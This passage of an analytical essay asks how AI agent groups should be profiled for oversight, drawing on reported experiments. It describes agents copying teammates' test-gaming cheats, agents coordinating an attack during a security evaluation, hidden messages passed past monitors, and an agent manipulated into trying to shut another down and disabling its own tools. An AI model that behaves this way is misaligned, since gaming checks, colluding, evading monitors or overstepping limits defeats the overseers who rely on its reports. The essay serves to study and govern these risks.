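These two figures probably overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. The teams produced their own records, so the agents that saw only honest work may have been given problems where cheating was less tempting. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled how many accepted cheats the record contained. One cheat raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with GPT-5.6 Luna, from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra. The effect is still large but varies a good deal between models.

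In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in their instructions, which said that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests, rather than to being in a team. Of 68 lone agents given the same sentence, 30 cheated, compared with only 4 of 68 team members who had an empty record and were not given it. A single agent with slightly different instructions can therefore behave much like a member of a group.

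Rejecting a cheat only partly protected against further cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. One likely reason is that every honest solution failed the faulty test, so even a rejected cheat showed agents a way to pass it. In a separate experiment, showing lone agents a working cheat, without mentioning a teammate, raised the number that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60.

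Warnings from honest agents worked better, but mainly when they came early. When the record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated. After one warning in the team's chat, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. If the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. No submission carried an "accepted" label. One agent in each network was instructed to cheat in every round, and 64 others always submitted honest work. Among the remaining agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of those with none.

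Some of this cheating may not have come from the planted cheater. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the faulty test, although they had no cheat to copy. The cheating stopped when the networks moved on to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rules. In a smaller experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem (70% compared with 32%) if they continued in the same conversation. The difference largely disappeared when a new agent took over with the first one's notes.

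The most important limit is that one model, Claude Opus 5.5, never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. This may not hold for Claude models in general. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Opus 4.7 often copied teammates' cheats and GPT-5.5 almost never did.

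Something similar has happened outside planned experiments. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI's agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Some of them reasoned that they should continue because their peers were doing it. Anderson cautions that agents probably found the others' messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so those that did may have been easier to persuade than most.

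### What a difference in behaviour means for a profile

Anderson points out that a group can behave badly in two ways. Contact with other agents may make each member behave worse, as in Vaid's teams, where individual agents broke a rule they would usually have followed alone. Or the group may behave worse as a whole, which is closer to what happened in the sepsis teams, where each coder could do its part properly while the finished program missed patients. An assessor could detect the spread of cheating by showing a single agent a teammate's accepted cheat, but would have to run the whole team to detect the sepsis problem.

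Other studies show that how agents behave alone is a poor guide to how they behave in groups. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025) reports that groups can develop biases even when their members have none. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, with some of the decisive facts known to only one member. For most models, the groups chose correctly in 17% to 36% of cases, whereas a single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

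None of this shows that groups are more agentic. The sepsis team and the single agent had the same data and targets, and no person intervened in either's work, so there is no reason to give them different autonomy scores. Their programs would have the same power over patients if a hospital used them, so their efficacy is the same. If the team lost sight of the safety target, its goal complexity might be lower. The team that misses more patients could therefore have the same profile as the single agent, or a lower one.

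The consulting groups are harder to score because they completed jobs that single agents refused. The group works on a wider range of tasks, so it could get a higher score for generality if an assessor scores what systems actually do. The wider range wouldn't raise its score if the assessor scores what systems are able to do, since the single agent could have written the same proposal.

A group that keeps trying to raise the bank's profits after some members object fits Chan and colleagues' definition of goal-directedness well. But it may not be more goal-directed than a single agent that gives up, because that agent may be pursuing another goal, avoiding harm to people, just as consistently. The agent's refusal shows which goal it puts first but is little evidence of how strongly it pursues goals in general.

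Anthropic also concluded from another experiment that models that are better at carrying out tasks are not necessarily better at cooperating. Three agents had to translate the same program into three different programming languages, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. Agents running on every model tested began to sabotage one another. With Mythos 5, 98% of the conflicts ended in a truce, while most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or never ended. However, agents running on the most capable models often locked the others out before making peace.

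An assessor who wants to know how a group will behave therefore needs to test its behavior separately from its profile. For the shop, the test could be a job where the owner's aims conflict, such as increasing repeat orders while making subscriptions easy to cancel. The assessor could give the whole job to one agent, then to the group, and compare how many steps a customer needs to cancel. The job has to resemble the group's real work, because a team running on Mythos Preview would look almost as safe as a single agent on the news task but far less safe on the sepsis task. According to Anderson, the safety reports that developers published with new models up to August 2026 contained almost no tests of groups.

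## Properties that only a group can have

Appointing a safety lead can change how the shop's group behaves without changing its profile. The existing dimensions may therefore omit something an assessor needs to know. Researchers wrote them for single systems, so they would leave out any property that a single system can't have.

Almost any fact about a group could go on a list of such properties, so a candidate for a new dimension should have to meet some conditions. Four seem reasonable:

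1. The property is undefined for a single agent, or has the same value for every single agent.
2. Groups can have more or less of it.
3. An assessor can measure it, at least roughly.
4. A higher or lower value calls for different oversight.

The first condition excludes familiar risks under new names. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same rule to exclude from its survey any risk that could arise in essentially the same way with one AI system. The last condition excludes trivial properties. For example, the time between the creation of a group's oldest and newest members meets the first three conditions but is of almost no use to a supervisor.

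### Eight candidates

Hammond and colleagues describe three ways groups fail. Agents with the same goal may fail to work together (miscoordination), agents with different goals may fail to cooperate (conflict), and agents may cooperate when people want them to compete or check one another (collusion). These are outcomes, whereas a profile should describe a group before anything goes wrong. Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors behind such failures. Some agents may know things that others don't, and a small change in one part of a network may transform the behaviour of the whole network. Training and competition may favour bad behaviour, and agents that keep adapting to one another may become unpredictable. Agents may also be unable to make promises that others can trust. The last two factors are emergent agency, in which a group develops goals or abilities that its members lack,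 and new openings for attackers. Most of these factors cover several mechanisms and are too broad to measure.

The table breaks some of these properties into narrower ones. It also draws on Reid and colleagues, who distinguish groups by their topology, how they divide goals, how members communicate and specialise, and whether members keep memories. The last row comes from research on societies of agents.

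| Property | Definition | Possible measure | What a high value would change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralisation, a feature of topology | How far contact runs through one member | Each member's number of links, compared with the busiest member's | Watch the central member most closely |
| Similarity | How alike members are in what they do and get wrong | Correlation between their errors on the same cases | Stop treating agreement as confirmation |
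| Spread | How readily members take up one another's behaviour | Number of members that copy a planted behaviour | Be ready to isolate members quickly |
| Capacity to collude | How well members can cooperate against people's wishes without detection | Success at passing hidden messages in a test | Put a check outside the group |
| Self-started communication | How much members communicate without a person prompting them | Messages between agents for each message from a person | Set an end date for exchanges |
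| Turnover | How fast the membership changes | Share of members replaced each week | Retest more often |
| Number of copies | How many instances of the same agent are running | A count | Limit their total activity |
| Independence of goals | How far members pursue their own goals at one another's expense | Share of staged conflicts in which a member puts its own goal first | Look for conflict and collusion as well as miscoordination |

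### Topology and similarity

Topology as a whole fails the second condition, because a ring and a hub with spokes differ in kind and not in degree. An assessor can grade particular features of it, such as centralisation. If member $i$ has $d_i$ links and the group has $n$ members, a standard formula from network science is

$$C = \frac{\sum_i (d_{\max} - d_i)}{(n-1)(n-2)}$$

The shop's group has a centralisation score of 1 because every agent deals only with the coordinator. A group of ten in which everyone can message everyone scores 0. Centralisation is undefined for a single agent because the formula divides zero by zero. The score can't fully describe a topology, because a ring of ten also scores 0 even though a message may need five steps to cross it, compared with one step when all ten agents are linked.

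Hammond and colleagues point out that the power lines whose failure is most likely to bring down a grid are not necessarily the largest or the most heavily loaded. Similarly, an assessor who monitors the most prominent agent in a group might overlook the one most important to the network.

Some effects that researchers attribute to networks don't need a group. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, and tested how many factual questions it could still answer from each version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. This loss depends on the number of rewrites rather than the number of agents. The same model did all the rewriting, and a single agent told to revise its own article eight times would probably lose about as much information.

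Similarity between agents is a better candidate for a property that only a group can have. Reid and colleagues give an invented example of five fraud-detection agents that all derive from one model. Fraudsters find a wording that this model misreads, all five agents pass the transactions, and the system reports high confidence because they agree. To detect this risk in advance, Reid and colleagues suggest comparing the agents' answers or calculating their entropy, which is zero when all the answers match. But entropy is also zero when all the agents are correct. An assessor would learn more by looking only at the cases that some agent gets wrong, as in the earlier research on reviewers with shared blind spots.

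Similarity between agents sometimes reduces failures. Hammond and colleagues simulated pairs of driving agents that had to clear a path for an emergency vehicle. Two agents running on the same unspecialised model failed in 2 of 40 simulations. When one agent had been trained on the American convention of pulling over to the right and the other on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left, they failed in 31 of 40. Less similar agents are less likely to fail together but more likely to get in each other's way. So although similarity meets all four conditions, a regulator could not simply set a maximum for it.

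### Spread and collusion

Ferrarotti, Campedelli and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI collective behavior needs an interactionist paradigm*, describe how agents learn from one another with a formula that shows what a lone agent lacks:

$$h_i^{(t+1)} = f_i\big(e_i^{(t+1)},\, d_i^{(t+1)}\big)$$

Here $h_i$ is agent $i$'s internal state, $e_i$ is what it observes in its environment, and $d_i$ is what it receives from other agents. A lone agent has no $d_i$, but it can still copy something it reads on a web page, so an assessor can test how easily one agent picks up bad behaviour. How far the behaviour then spreads depends on the other agents and on which agents can contact which others.

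An assessor could measure how a behaviour spreads through a group with a number from epidemiology, $R$, which here is the average number of agents that pick up the behaviour from each agent that has it. If $R = 2$ in a large group, a behaviour that starts with one agent reaches $1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15$ agents after three rounds, including the first. If $R = 0.5$, it reaches about two agents in total and dies out. The experiments on cheating suggest that $R$ would vary with the model, the task and whether an honest agent gives a warning first, so an assessor would have to measure it for particular behaviours.

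High values are possible in principle. Hammond and colleagues cite a study in which a single manipulated image could spread harmful instructions through a network of up to a million agents, in a number of steps that grows only logarithmically with the size of the network. If the number of affected agents doubled each round, 20 rounds would be enough, since $2^{20}$ is just over a million. Cutting all contact would prevent this, but it would also stop agents from passing on useful skills, which, as Ferrarotti and colleagues point out, spread by the same route.

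Collusion is harder to measure. Hammond and colleagues report a case from Germany, where many petrol stations adopted pricing algorithms from 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, which strongly suggests that the algorithms had learned to keep prices high, as they could have done without being instructed to.

An assessor can look for collusion by measuring how much one agent's action $A_1$ reveals about another's, $A_2$, given the circumstances $Z$, written $I(A_1; A_2 \mid Z)$. The result depends heavily on what $Z$ includes. Two petrol stations that merely follow the wholesale price look like colluders if $Z$ leaves that price out, while two that keep prices high by watching each other may look independent if $Z$ includes every past price. Comparing margins before and after stations adopted the algorithms avoids this problem, although something else may have changed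 at the same time.

An assessor can test the capacity to collude more directly by asking agents to hide messages from a monitor. In an experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 got hidden messages past an equally capable overseer 26% of the time, and GPT-3.5 18% of the time. Success rates rose when sender and receiver shared background knowledge that the overseer lacked. These models are old, and current ones may do much better. In the shop, the release agent's review would be worthless if that agent colluded with the coders, so the owner would need a check that none of them could influence.

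### Turnover, copies and separate goals

Turnover only just meets the first condition, because a single agent can also change when its developer updates the model. But a group can change gradually. If the shop owner replaced a different one of the ten original agents each week, none of the agents an assessor had tested would remain after ten weeks, although no more than a tenth of the group would have changed at once. Reid and colleagues advise retesting any agent after a software update. They also describe groups whose members find and start working with agents they did not previously know about. An annual assessment of such a group would be nearly useless.

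The number of copies is the easiest property to count, but it is the weakest candidate for a dimension. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) notes that commercial chatbots serve billions of users without forming lasting relationships or influencing one another. Adding another million copies would create no new interactions to supervise. The number matters when the copies' effects add up, as in attacks that use many weak machines to overwhelm a website, but a group's efficacy score should already include those effects. An assessor should record the number but not treat it as a dimension.

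Lee and colleagues propose four conditions for calling a population of agents a society: members have their own objectives, they live under shared rules, they make their own decisions, and enough of them interact for long enough to produce patterns that can't be explained by any one member. In their view, no group of AI agents yet meets all four. They exclude groups that consist of a planner, an executor and a reviewer, because such agents exist only to serve a common goal. By this standard the shop's ten agents are not a society, and adding more coders would not make them one.

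Lee and colleagues want researchers to turn these conditions into adjustable variables, which would make them candidates for dimensions. Three of the four add little to a profile, because autonomy already has a scale, rules can also apply to a single agent, and the fourth condition combines the number of agents with how much they interact. The remaining condition, independence of goals, is new and helps an assessor decide which of Hammond and colleagues' three failures to look for.

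Reid and colleagues illustrate a property that only a group can have with two agents at an invented retailer. One keeps products in stock, and the other limits the cash tied up in unsold goods. When the second requires approval for orders above $10,000, the first splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Both do their jobs well, but the company loses its bulk discounts and sometimes runs out of stock anyway. A profile of either agent alone would show only a competent system with a modest goal.

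### Six agents on two chat servers

Most of these examples come from simulations or are invented. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) observed agents in a more open setting. They gave six agents email accounts, lasting memory, and computers on which they could run any command. Four agents (Ash, Flux, Jarvis and Quinn) ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and shared a Discord server. The other two, Doug and Mira, ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. For two weeks, twenty researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

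Shapira and colleagues also rated the agents individually on a scale of autonomy from 0 to 5. They put the agents' understanding at level 2, because the agents could carry out well-defined tasks but did not reliably recognise when to hand control back to a person. Yet the agents took actions appropriate to level 4, such as installing software and changing their own configuration. This gap helps explain why Ash, for example, disabled its own email program to protect a stranger's secret, while leaving the email it was trying to delete on the provider's server.

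The rating does not explain what passed between the agents. One researcher persuaded Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added invented holidays with instructions for each. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to make Flux shut down by emailing it. Ash also sent the link to Jarvis without being asked. A test of Ash alone could have shown that strangers could manipulate it, but not that they could reach Jarvis through it.

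The spread of behaviour also did some good. A researcher separately asked Doug and Mira to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two later discussed it, Doug warned that the request looked like an attempt to probe their systems, and Mira agreed to stop complying. Both ran on the same model, so an assessor who measured similarity only by which model each agent used would have expected them to respond alike.

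A similarity between Doug and Mira mattered more in another test. A researcher emailed both agents, claiming to be their owner and saying that an impostor had taken over the owner's Discord account. Both rightly rejected the email, and one praised their agreement as "good redundancy". But both had checked the story by asking the Discord account that the email said was stolen. If the email had been true, both would have been wrong, and their agreement would only have increased confidence in the wrong answer.

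The study also provides the best evidence here on self-started communication. People initiated most of the agents' actions. Even when told to act autonomously, the agents rarely used the scheduled check-ins that would have let them do so, partly because the scheduling software was faulty. Once a conversation had begun, however, it could last a long time. After a researcher told Ash and Flux to respond to each other's messages, they continued for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. During that exchange, they designed a protocol for coordinating agents without being asked.

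An autonomy score would show that no one was directing this exchange, but not that the agents were giving each other their next instructions, which is why the exchange had no natural end. The property therefore overlaps with autonomy but needs a specific remedy, such as an expiry date on any conversation between agents.

Shapira and colleagues say that communication between agents creates situations with no equivalent for a single agent. In their main example, Flux read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, took them for those of a second Flux, and began posting its source code to compare. This example is less clear than the constitution, because a lone agent that reread its own posts might make the same mistake. The researchers were looking for failures and did not estimate how often they happen, so the study shows that these problems can occur but not that they are common.

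### Whether these properties belong in a profile

A serious objection to adding any of these properties to a profile is that they are risk factors, not dimensions of agenticness. Ten agents that make the same mistakes are no less goal-directed than ten that make different ones. Hammond and colleagues call the items on their list risk factors, and only one of the seven, emergent agency, concerns new goals or capabilities at the group level.

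A group can succeed at tasks that its members mostly fail at alone, but the existing dimensions already cover much of this property. In a study that Hammond and colleagues describe, single models succeeded in writing deliberately vulnerable code less than 3% of the time. When a user divided the work between a capable model with strict safeguards and a weaker model without them, the pair succeeded 43% of the time. An assessor who scored the pair as one system would find that it could do a wider range of tasks than either model alone, and wouldn't need a new dimension to record this.

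Defenders of the new dimensions can reply that governance scales were always meant to track risk. Chan and colleagues chose their four characteristics to anticipate harms, and Reid and colleagues say that an agent's level of autonomy shapes its "capability and risk profile". If a profile is meant to show how much supervision a system needs, it seems perverse to leave out how fast a fault would spread.

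This reply is right about the purpose of the scales, but their purpose does not determine what they measure. Doctors take a patient's temperature to look for illness, and blood pressure can also indicate illness, but it is not a kind of temperature. Similarly, many things can make a system riskier without making it more agentic, including how vulnerable its users are.

Dignum and Dignum reply differently, arguing that true agency emerges only in relation to others, so an agent that acts alone is autonomous but not agentic. On this view, some properties of groups could be part of agency itself. The argument is strongest for abilities such as negotiating, keeping commitments and following shared norms. It gives little reason to include turnover or correlated errors, which are not abilities.

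If the objection is right, an assessor should keep the existing dimensions and attach a separate record of the group's structure. Dung's rule for ranking systems would then use only the profile, and no group would count as more agentic just because its members were alike.

If the reply is right, the properties become extra rows in the profile. Lone agents would have no meaningful score on those rows, so an assessor could not check whether a group exceeds its members there. Dung's rule also requires each score to have a clear upward direction, but neither more nor less similarity consistently means more risk. The assessor would have to split similarity into how often members fail together and how often their conventions clash.

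The choice matters most when a law ties supervision to a score. Suppose a regulator requires continuous monitoring of any system that reaches a set level on any dimension. Ten agents that only draft advice for doctors might score low on every existing dimension, yet copy one another's errors within hours. Extra rows would bring them under the rule, while a separate record would not unless the rule mentioned it. The objection gives the more convincing account of what agenticness means, and a regulator who accepts it can still cover these agents by writing a rule that refers to both the profile and the record.
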